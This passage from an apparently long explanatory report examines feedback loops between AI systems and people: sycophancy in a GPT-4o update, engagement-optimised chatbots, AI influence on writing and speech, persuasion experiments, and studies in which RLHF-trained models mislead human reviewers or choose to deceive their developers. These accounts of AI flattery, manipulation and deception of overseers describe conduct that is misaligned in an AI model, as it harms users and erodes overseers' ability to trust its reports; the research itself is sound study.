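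OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The more specific account of 2 May describes an update that combined several changes, including new uses of feedback and memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of these changes was the reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

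An invented example shows how an added signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the user ratings make up a fifth of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up two fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. The two answers tie when the ratings make up one third. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse which answer training rewards, even if neither signal is faulty.

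Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related issues such as emotional reliance, but its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

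Approval therefore served both as a training signal and as a reason to release the model. A trial of this kind cannot independently check training that rewards approval, because a model that has learned to win approval will do well in both. The experts' doubts were more useful because the experts were judging the model against a description of how it should behave.

The case is good evidence that optimising for users' reactions can make a widely used chatbot more sycophantic, but it does not isolate the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. It published no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal, and no evidence that the model had changed its users in ways that led to better ratings. People could have clicked thumbs up just because they enjoyed the flattery. Some influence on users' beliefs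 seems likely, since a user who accepts a false reassurance will tend to rate it well, but training on clicks made soon after an answer cannot reward effects that take months to appear.

### Training for longer conversations

Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with fictional characters and artificial friends, deliberately optimised for engagement two years earlier. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe experiments with a six-billion-parameter model that they had trained further on novels. They built small reward models from users' ordinary behaviour, which cost nothing to collect. One learned to predict whether the user would send another message after a given reply, and another whether the user would keep the reply instead of pressing a button to get a different one.

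The researchers did not retrain the chatbot with these scores. It wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score. They then compared groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days with a group whose chatbot had no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for another reply | Users active on day 30 |
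|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user keeps the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best method would have raised that to about 13%. The advantage grew over the month, as users of the reward models left more slowly.

The reward model that prolonged conversations the most brought back fewer people than the others. The margins of error for the last column are about 4.5 points, so the difference is probably real. It may arise because some replies keep a conversation going without satisfying the user, for instance by withholding what the user asked for. Developers who measured only conversation length would have preferred the version that kept fewer users.

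Explicit ratings were less useful. About 84% of the ratings on the app gave the maximum of four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error, while one that predicted ratings of at least three stars lengthened them by almost 10%. Most of the information came from the few replies that people disliked.

Chai's method selects replies for their effect on behaviour, because its reward model learned which earlier replies people had gone on to answer. This is influence only in a narrow sense, since any entertaining reply has the same effect. The longer-term result is more ambiguous because, as with the recommender at Kuaishou, a higher return rate could reflect a habit or a better product, and the researchers did not measure users' wellbeing, beliefs or tastes. Usage also depends on factors unrelated to persuasion, such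 as speed. Adding one second to the chatbot's response time shortened conversations by 3%.

Irvine and colleagues also planned to retrain both the chatbot and the reward model in turn on the latest conversations. This would have completed the feedback loop that Williams and colleagues later simulated. Williams and colleagues note that two of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms publicly known to optimise for some form of user feedback. In one, a man died by suicide after conversations on Chai's app. Williams and colleagues consider the chatbot's messages consistent with the behaviour in their experiments. But two cases cannot establish that training on user feedback was the cause, particularly since companionship apps may attract more vulnerable users. A chatbot that was never trained on user feedback can also write dangerous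 messages by imitating the text it learned from.

### Flattery that changes people and pleases them

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments on how flattering answers affect the people who rate them, which none of these cases establishes. Participants discussed a conflict with an AI that was either sycophantic or not. Those who used the sycophantic AI became less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. Yet in two of the experiments, they rated its answers as better, trusted it more, and said they were more likely to use it again.

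In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view, which may partly explain the effect. The AI could therefore have influenced users through what it left out, without saying anything false.

The effects also appeared across a broad population, not only among people who were vulnerable or unfamiliar with technology. Unlike in the experiment with 2% gameable users, a chatbot would not need to identify anyone to gain from flattery, because flattering everyone would raise its average rating.

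If developers trained a chatbot on ratings like these, they would favour answers that made people less willing to make peace, but not necessarily because the answers had that effect. Even if flattering answers had no influence on what people did about a conflict, people would probably still enjoy hearing that they were right, and training would favour the same answers. The influence would be a side effect of selection for pleasing answers, as in the simulated therapy conversations, but it could still affect a very large number of people.

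Someone who does not make up with a friend may have fewer people to talk to and spend more time with the chatbot. If developers then trained or selected the chatbot for return visits, they would be rewarding the damage to the friendship as well as the flattery. This is speculative, because the experiments measured people's intentions, not their later friendships or use of AI. Testing it would require following users for months and measuring how much of their extra use came from changes in their relationships.

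### What developers say they measure

Developers differ in how openly they use engagement. Irvine and colleagues say companies often want to maximise retention, and Meta chose between versions of its chatbot characters by how much people used them. OpenAI has rejected time spent as a goal but still considers user reactions. In May 2025, it said the results it examines when testing a new model on a small share of users include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

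After the failed update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when trials with users went well and the only evidence against a model was its testers' judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some models earlier. These changes would make it harder for a model to be released merely because users approved of it. But approval is still one of the training signals, and a sycophancy test can miss behaviour that appears only with certain users.

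OpenAI also said that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when people find out later that an answer was bad, such as when a traveller arrives at a hotel and learns that the chatbot never made the reservation it claimed to have made. But a longer period also gives the chatbot more time to influence the user's rating. A user who has come to enjoy a risky habit, or to depend on the chatbot's reassurance, might sincerely report being satisfied a year later.

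## How predictive text and chatbots change what people write and think

A chatbot that changes how people write can influence later models trained on that writing, even if nobody rates the chatbot's answers. No experiment has tested this whole process, but researchers have studied most of its steps.

### Suggestions while people write

The predictive keyboard on a phone is the simplest case, because it shows people a predicted next word before they have chosen one. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) asked people to caption twelve photographs. Harvard SEAS's *Predictive text systems change what we write* describes the three versions of the keyboard: one hid its suggestions, one always showed three possible next words, as phones do, and one showed suggestions only when its confidence in them was high. When suggestions were visible, people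 wrote shorter captions with fewer words that the system had not predicted. This may be partly because people accepted the suggested words and partly because they left out details that the keyboard did not suggest.

In a dissertation covering several such experiments, Arnold (2020) found that suggesting whole phrases made writing even more predictable than suggesting single words did. When the suggested phrases leaned positive, people wrote more positive text.

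This could feed back into training. Suppose four words would suit a caption equally well and the keyboard suggests one of them. If writers take the suggestion a fifth of the time and otherwise choose freely, the suggested word appears in 40% of captions and each of the others in 20%. The lowest average loss a model could reach when predicting which of the four appears falls from 1.39 to 1.33 nats. A model retrained on these captions would give the suggested word twice the probability of any alternative and suggest it again, even though the writers had no preference to begin with.

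The change in people's captions was a side effect. But if a phone company tested several keyboards and kept the one whose suggestions people accepted most often, it would favor any keyboard that got its users into the habit of writing in standard phrases.

Suggestions can also carry opinions. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reports an experiment with 1,506 people in which a writing assistant favoured one side of an issue. The assistant changed both the views people expressed in their text and their answers in a later survey. The survey adds evidence because people could have copied opinions into their text without holding them. In *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), an experiment on gender stereotypes in stories, the researchers told participants that relying entirely on suggestions might affect their pay. Even so, 28.5% of those who had suggestions used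 them for more than 90% of the words in at least one story and received a warning.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how suggestions could change what people think as well as what they type. A suggestion appears while the writer is still working out what to say, and draws attention to one way of framing the subject. The writer then adapts it to their own tone and experiences, so the system's framing becomes part of their own reasoning. The paper compares this to how news coverage influences which issues the public considers important. Because its evidence is not strictly causal, the paper offers only a possible explanation for the effect in the larger experiment.

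AI suggestions may change some people's writing style more than others'. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) finds the pattern its title describes. If one system pulls everyone towards the same style, the people whose own style was furthest from it change their writing the most. Their text then gives later models fewer examples of their original styles, which could make those models' suggestions fit them even less well.

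### Chatbot words in unscripted speech

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, words that it overused, such as "delve" and "intricate", became much more common in scientific papers. Scientists may have picked up the words, or they may only have pasted in sentences that the chatbot wrote. Studying speech helps to separate these explanations. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 talks from machine learning conferences and found that words typical of chatbots had become more common in both abstracts and talks. But speakers often prepare a talk in writing, so some of the words in the talks may also have come directly from a chatbot.

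*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 1,326 episodes of conversational podcasts about science and technology, half from before 2022 and half from 2023 to 2025, with equal numbers from each podcast. Of 34 words associated with AI, 20 occurred in the recordings, and together these became about 23% more common. The study also tracked 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve". Those rose by only about 3% on average, which could easily be chance, and roughly as many fell as rose.

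The synonyms make it less likely that podcast guests had simply started to speak more formally. But several of the AI-associated words were already becoming more common in writing before ChatGPT, so chatbots may have favoured words that were on the rise anyway. Use of "align" rose by 37%, perhaps because people were talking more about aligning AI with human values. Even 22 million words of speech is a small sample for rare words. Uses of "delve" rose from about 30 to about 50, which was not statistically significant, while "realm", another word that chatbots supposedly favour, became significantly less common.

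The mix of speakers also changed, even though the numbers of episodes were equal. Episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast became longer, so it supplied 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the change in speech, since nobody knows how people would have spoken without it.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, try to estimate ChatGPT's effect on the words people speak. Their updated analysis covers 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier judged to be spontaneous conversation. They had GPT models edit texts that people wrote, mostly before ChatGPT existed, and scored each word by how much more often it appeared in the edited versions. For each high-scoring word, they built a comparison from words that the models neither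 favoured nor avoided, weighted so that their combined frequency followed the same course as the favoured word's before ChatGPT's release. If "delve" was already becoming more common, for example, its comparison should have been rising in the same way. Any gap that opened after the release is their estimate of ChatGPT's effect.

The table gives this gap for "delve", measured as the share of episodes in which someone said it:

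| Type of podcast | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Most recent months, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all types | +9% | −35% |

The 95% confidence interval for the rise in science and technology podcasts runs from 22% to 63%. The smaller rise in the general sample could be due to chance, and sports podcasts showed a slight decline. Other words followed a similar pattern at first. Of the 36 words with the highest scores, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts relative to their comparisons, and the increase was clear for 13 of them. The researchers also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates, and found no such increase on average.

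This is better evidence of influence than a comparison of two periods, because an existing trend could explain the result only if it changed course at the right moment, and mainly for the words that GPT models favour. It still depends on chatbots not having affected the comparison words. It also cannot distinguish people who learned a word from ChatGPT from those who heard it from a colleague or read it in someone else's AI-written report.

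Yakura and colleagues tested whether people pick up a chatbot's words in an experiment with 496 participants. Each played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms at random, for example "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The random choice of synonym rules out existing preferences as the cause. However, the experiment covered a single session, so it does not show how long the effect lasts.

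People pick up words from one another to a similar degree. But millions of people talk to the same few AI models, so a quirk in one model reaches all its users at once.

The fall of "delve" shows that this influence can reverse. Its use peaked around mid-2024, when the press and social media were treating it as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI was replacing the model that had favoured it. Some speakers may have begun to avoid the word so they wouldn't sound like a chatbot, and people would also have seen it less often because newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, have stayed more common. In the mathematics of retraining, human writing can steady the loop only if it does not follow the model permanently. Data from Yakura and colleagues suggest that human language keeps some independence, although they conclude that it is no longer an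 independent anchor for training.

None of this is evidence that training selected "delve" for its effect on speech. Anderson and colleagues cite research that traces such overuse to training on human feedback, in which annotators may have preferred answers that sounded polished. An annotator would have rated the answer within minutes, and a podcast guest repeating the word a year later would not affect that rating. The word's spread would also barely reduce a later model's average prediction loss, because "delve" occurs only about four times in a million words of these conversations.

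### Judgements that drift towards a model's

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) built a feedback loop from people to a model and back to other people. They showed 50 participants groups of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sadder, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it labelled 65% of new groups "sad".

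Another 50 people then did the task with the network's help. They gave their own answer first, saw the network's answer, and could then change theirs. Before working with the network, they had answered "sad" in 49.9% of cases. While they worked with it, 56.3% of their first answers were "sad" overall, and in the last of six blocks, 61.4% were. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for the same face, so they had absorbed its bias and were not just copying its answers.

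The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. Glickman and Sharot trained one version on correct labels with 3% switched from "happy" to "sad", and it answered "sad" exactly 53% of the time. They trained another on random labels, of which 53% were "sad", and it answered "sad" every time. That is the best strategy when the faces give no clue to the label, because always saying "sad" matches 53% of the labels, while saying it at random 53% of the time matches only about 50%.

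So the amplification depends partly on how a system turns its predictions into answers. A model trained on the random labels could correctly assign "sad" a 53% probability, and the exaggeration would appear only when someone asked it for a single answer. A keyboard does something similar when it shows only the three most likely words.

When people replaced the network, the bias did not grow. A second group studied the first group's answers and then said "sad" 55% of the time, and a third group that saw the second group's answers did not become measurably more biased. This was partly because people pay less attention to other people than to an AI. Participants changed their answer 33% of the time when the network disagreed with them, but only 11% of the time when another person did. In other versions, the researchers told participants that the network's answers came from a person, or that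 a person's answers came from an AI. Participants became more biased in both versions, though less than when they knowingly worked with the network. This suggests that the bias grew both because the network's answers were more biased and because people readily defer to an AI.

Glickman and Sharot trained the network only once, on earlier answers, so its influence on later participants was purely a side effect. The experiment also stopped before completing a second round. If the researchers had trained a new network on the last group's answers, its bias might have been even stronger, or people might have noticed that too many happy faces were getting the wrong label.

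Another experiment, with 120 people, suggests that people would not easily notice a biased algorithm's influence on them. Participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, and saw estimates from three algorithms. One was always right, one overestimated by about 25 points, and one made errors in both directions. The biased algorithm raised participants' estimates by about two points, while the accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The researchers measured equal influence from these two algorithms, but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

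Glickman and Sharot also asked Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of its pictures showed white men. Participants looked at six faces of different races and sexes and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. The share who picked a white man rose from 32% to 38% after they saw some of the generated pictures. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns did not change significantly. As with the word game, nobody knows how long the effect lasts outside the laboratory.

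### Open and covert persuasion

The people in these experiments changed even though no one was trying to persuade them. A chatbot used to persuade people can have a much larger effect, at least for a while. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) finds that a conversation with an AI shifts people's opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model.

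Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how much further agreement rose than after a chat about something neutral:

| Who did the persuading | Rise in agreement (points) |
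|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers raised it by 7 pence, even though the canvassers' firm had spent years raising money for the charity.

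The AI seems to have won because it produced more text. It wrote 294 words per message and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a partner said something false.

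Most of the persuasive effect faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation remained after one month. If the effect kept fading at that rate, almost nothing would remain after ten months, so the small part that survives may be quite durable. If so, the effects of repeated conversations could add up, but participants in these experiments didn't have enough conversations to test this.

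Participants in such experiments know that the other side is arguing for something and agree to listen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

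Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. These correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The true covert effect could be zero or a few times larger than measured, because with three equal groups a simple comparison would have a margin of error of around 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow that range. Covert argument was still clearly much weaker than a conversation devoted to the topic, probably in part because people seldom bring up any particular economic policy with a chatbot.

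In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared in the real world. The field experiment supports that view for covert persuasion on a single issue. It is weaker evidence about subjects that a user discusses with a chatbot every day, such as a divorce or an illness, because the chatbot would have many more chances to influence them.

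In both 2026 experiments, the researchers set the aim of persuading people. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models to argue for a position, and Velez and colleagues built their chatbot to argue covertly. The experiments therefore measured how much a system can influence people when it tries to, but did not test whether ordinary training would lead a system to try.

They do suggest how easily companies could select for such influence. By the usual statistical standards, a company would need about 120 users in each group to detect a shift of 0.36 standard deviations, and about 13,600 to detect one of 0.034. Large companies test chatbots on far more people than that, so they could select for even the covert effect, but only if they measured something that the opinion affected. An opinion about economic policy probably has little effect on whether someone returns to a chatbot the next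 day, but an opinion about the chatbot itself could have a large effect.

### From people's text to the next model

How much of this influence reaches later models depends first on how much of their training text carries it. The estimate that a quarter of crawlable web pages contain AI writing excludes text that people wrote unaided after picking up a chatbot's habits. Anderson and colleagues also point out that, for a growing number of texts, nobody can tell whether a person wrote them. They call this human-authorship indeterminacy. Estimating how much human writing AI has influenced requires starting with text known to be human, so the best evidence comes from speech.

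The speech data suggest that the influence on vocabulary is real but small, since it mostly concerns rare words. However, a small share of text can still have a large effect on a model if the model has little else to learn from on that subject. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using text about AI. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant, described situations to it, and asked it to choose between two actions in each. In one situation, the model is designing its successor, and can either make it follow the developers' goals or make it loyal to the model's own goals and hide this from the people checking it.

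The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model chose the misaligned action, meaning the one that goes against what its developers intend:

| Training data | Questions related to the added text | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories and articles about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories and articles about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

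The added text made up only about 1% of the training data, but it consisted of thousands of documents on each situation in the related questions, including invented research papers, news articles and science fiction. On those narrow subjects, it probably outweighed the rest of the training data. If it had simply mixed with everything else, it would have changed the model's predictions by about 1%.

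Other language models wrote all of these documents, so the experiment also shows that model-written text can change how a later model behaves. In the harmful version, which Tice and colleagues call self-fulfilling misalignment, people predict that AI will deceive its makers, a model learns from those predictions how an AI assistant behaves, and the predictions come true. This is the performative prediction described earlier, except that the model's behaviour changes instead of people's.

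The evidence is stronger for the hopeful version, in which text about well-behaved AI makes models behave better. Such text greatly reduced misaligned choices, even on questions it did not cover. Text about misbehaving AI raised them by only six points on related questions and not at all on others. Removing text about AI had a larger effect, but the filter also removed passages about sinister non-human characters and discarded about 9% of the data in total. The models therefore differed in more than their exposure to predictions about AI.

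Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same chatbot training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra stories about misbehaviour now did better than the ordinary one, which would be unexpected if predictions were simply self-fulfilling. The researchers suggest that exposure to more bad behaviour may have made it easier to train away. All the scores come from choices between two written options, and a small model that picks the right option might still act differently when using real tools on a long task.

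In the experiment, researchers decided what the added documents would describe and did not test whether using chatbots changes what people write about AI. It probably does, since a user whose chatbot lied to them may well post about it, and the post may become training data for a later model. Next-word training would not reward or penalize the first chatbot for this effect. Developers, however, can now see that text about AI affects their models, and those who add stories about well-behaved AI are choosing a prediction because they expect training on it to make it come true.

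## What the loop does to human oversight

Human oversight means people checking, rating, correcting or stopping an AI system. Much of it relies on human judgement to measure how well the system works. Annotators' choices train reward models, testers' impressions inform decisions about releases, and users' complaints alert a company to faults. But a reviewer's verdict depends on how convincing an answer is as well as how good it is, so training that rewards favourable verdicts can make answers better or just more convincing.

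Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. Reviewers approve 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The developers then train the chatbot on approval. The middle column below describes a new version that makes as many mistakes but argues for them so well that reviewers approve 45% of its wrong answers. The last column describes a version that has improved.

| | Before training | More convincing | More accurate |
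|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 700 | 807 |
| Right answers approved | 630 | 630 | 726 |
| Wrong answers approved | 60 | 135 | 39 |
| Approval rate | 69% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Wrong share of approved answers | 8.7% | 17.6% | 5% |

The approval rate is the same for both new versions. Developers who assumed their reviewers were as hard to fool as before would conclude that accuracy had risen from 70% to about 81%. In the middle column, accuracy has not risen, and someone who relies on approved answers is twice as likely to get a wrong one.

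A model still gains more approval by being right than by being convincing. Correcting a wrong answer raises its chance of approval from 20% to 90%, while arguing for it more skilfully raises the chance only to 45%. But when a question is too hard for the model to answer correctly, it can raise its score only through persuasion. Persuasion also weakens the incentive to be accurate, because once reviewers approve 45% of wrong answers, correcting one gains 45 percentage points instead of 70.

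### An experiment with real reviewers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval has this effect on people. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In one task, a seven-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to questions about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs.

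The researchers trained the first model against a reward model that had learned either from general preferences between chatbot answers or from people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34.

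Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students who could program then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| | Answers, general reward model | Answers, task-specific reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
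| Reviewers' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, reviewers choosing between two answers did worse than chance after training. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort does not explain this. After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more coherent and their faulty programs were harder to read.

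The size of these effects is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, attribute much of the result to serious bugs. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward an answer for sounding plausible but not for being right. The model in training usually received only the beginning of the passage, which in about 88% of cases was too little to settle the question. They repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and revised prompts, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, whose training had a milder fault, shortened problem descriptions.

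The original researchers replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people in a hurry cannot check a long document either. That fairly describes some oversight, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should also lack the passage. Without it, most of the questions were too hard for the model, which left persuasion as the main way to raise its score. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence of what training does when neither the model nor its scorer can find the truth, but a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people.

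Later research has found related effects. In *Machine Bullshit*, a 2025 paper on language models' disregard for truth, training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, an increase of 48%. In a simulated marketplace, the training also made four kinds of misleading language more common, including paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). On political questions the increases were smaller, between about 4% and 10%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when a bias in people's preferences carries over to a reward model and then changes a chatbot's behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier research with OpenAI in which models could increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on.

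### Harmful predictions that stay accurate

A self-fulfilling prediction is harder for a reviewer to catch than a wrong answer, because the outcome matches it. The problem is serious in medicine. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) studies models that help doctors decide whom to treat.

Doctors sometimes reserve a scarce or burdensome treatment for the patients with the best prospects. A hypothetical hospital has always treated all its patients, who fall into two groups of equal size. With treatment, 80% of group A and 50% of group B survive for a year, while only 30% of group B would survive without it. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly forecasts 80% and 50%. The hospital then starts treating only patients whose forecast is above 60%.

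| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival in group A | 80% | 80% |
| Survival in group B | 50% | 30% |
| Discrimination | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Discrimination, a standard measure of a medical model's accuracy, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Here it improves because the model has driven the two groups' outcomes further apart. One in five patients in group B dies who would otherwise have lived, yet a hospital that monitored only discrimination would think the model was working better. Van Amsterdam and his co-authors prove that discrimination cannot fall under such a rule if the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the treatment never does harm.

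A calibration check does show that something is wrong, since the model forecast that 50% of group B would survive and only 30% did. But the error would have been just as large if the forecast had led doctors to give group B better care and 70% had survived, so the check can't distinguish harm from benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that fits past data perfectly can stay calibrated after deployment only if it changed no treatment that affected outcomes. A hospital should therefore expect a useful model to lose its calibration.

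The warning also disappears when the hospital retrains the model. The new records show 30% survival in group B, so the model forecasts 30%. The hospital keeps withholding treatment, and the forecast comes true. This model is performatively stable, and an audit of its accuracy would find nothing wrong. The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a fixed threshold. They do not extend to treatments that doctors give first to the patients at greatest risk.

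A reward model can hide a change in the same way. If developers retrain it on the latest verdicts in the approval example, it learns that reviewers approve 45% of wrong answers. Because that prediction is accurate, the reward model's loss doesn't show that reviewers used to approve only 20%.

### Which preferences should count

Oversight is harder when an AI system can change what people want than when everyone agrees on the better outcome, such as a patient surviving. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than encouraging good habits does. Alice ends up eating badly and is sincerely content, though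 this would have horrified her at the start.

Carroll and his co-authors model such cases by letting a person's scores for the AI's actions depend on their state of mind, which those actions can change. In another example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would score the first theory −100, but seeing it would make him a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one +100. The total is zero after two rounds and 100 after three. An AI that maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at the time will therefore convert him if it looks at least three rounds ahead.

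No single policy is best by the standards of both versions of Bob, and the scores alone cannot settle which version to trust. If the AI were coaching Bob to exercise, which he dreaded at first and later valued, the same scores could describe a good influence. Carroll and his co-authors compare eight standards that a designer might use and find a flaw in each:

| Standard for judging the AI | Main weakness |
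|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Their final preferences | Excuses any influence that ends in approval |
| Their initial preferences | Can stop people from changing their minds for good reasons |
| The preferences they would have had without the AI | Gives no credit for helping people improve on those preferences |
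| Preferences at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | May leave the AI almost nothing it can do |
| The immediate reaction only | Can still reward clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every version of the person must be at least as well off as without the AI | Often permits only inaction |

Serving a person's initial preferences can backfire in a second way, which Carroll and his co-authors illustrate with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though being one would not make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him to become a poet and keep him one after he has come to hate it.

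Training an AI with a shorter time horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, but it also hides later harms, such as the loss of trust in a website that uses clickbait. A longer horizon reveals those harms but gives other kinds of influence more time to work.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual method of training chatbots on human feedback comes closest to using final preferences, because reviewers judge an answer after it has already influenced them. That influence may be trivial over a few minutes, but when someone has used a companion chatbot for years, their approval could be partly a result of the chatbot's influence.

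### Waiting for the outcome

One remedy is to ask people to rate an assistant after they have seen the results of its advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with shopping assistants. The assistant knew the features of three products, and the shopper had to ask about them. In ordinary training, a simulated shopper rated the assistant straight after the conversation. Ratings rose steadily while the shopper's actual benefit fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had a resolution that neither had.

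In the alternative method, the simulated shopper rated the assistant only after making a decision and learning how it had turned out. Another language model can supply the outcome, provided it does not base that outcome on what the assistant said. The assistant then cannot get a better rating by raising false hopes.

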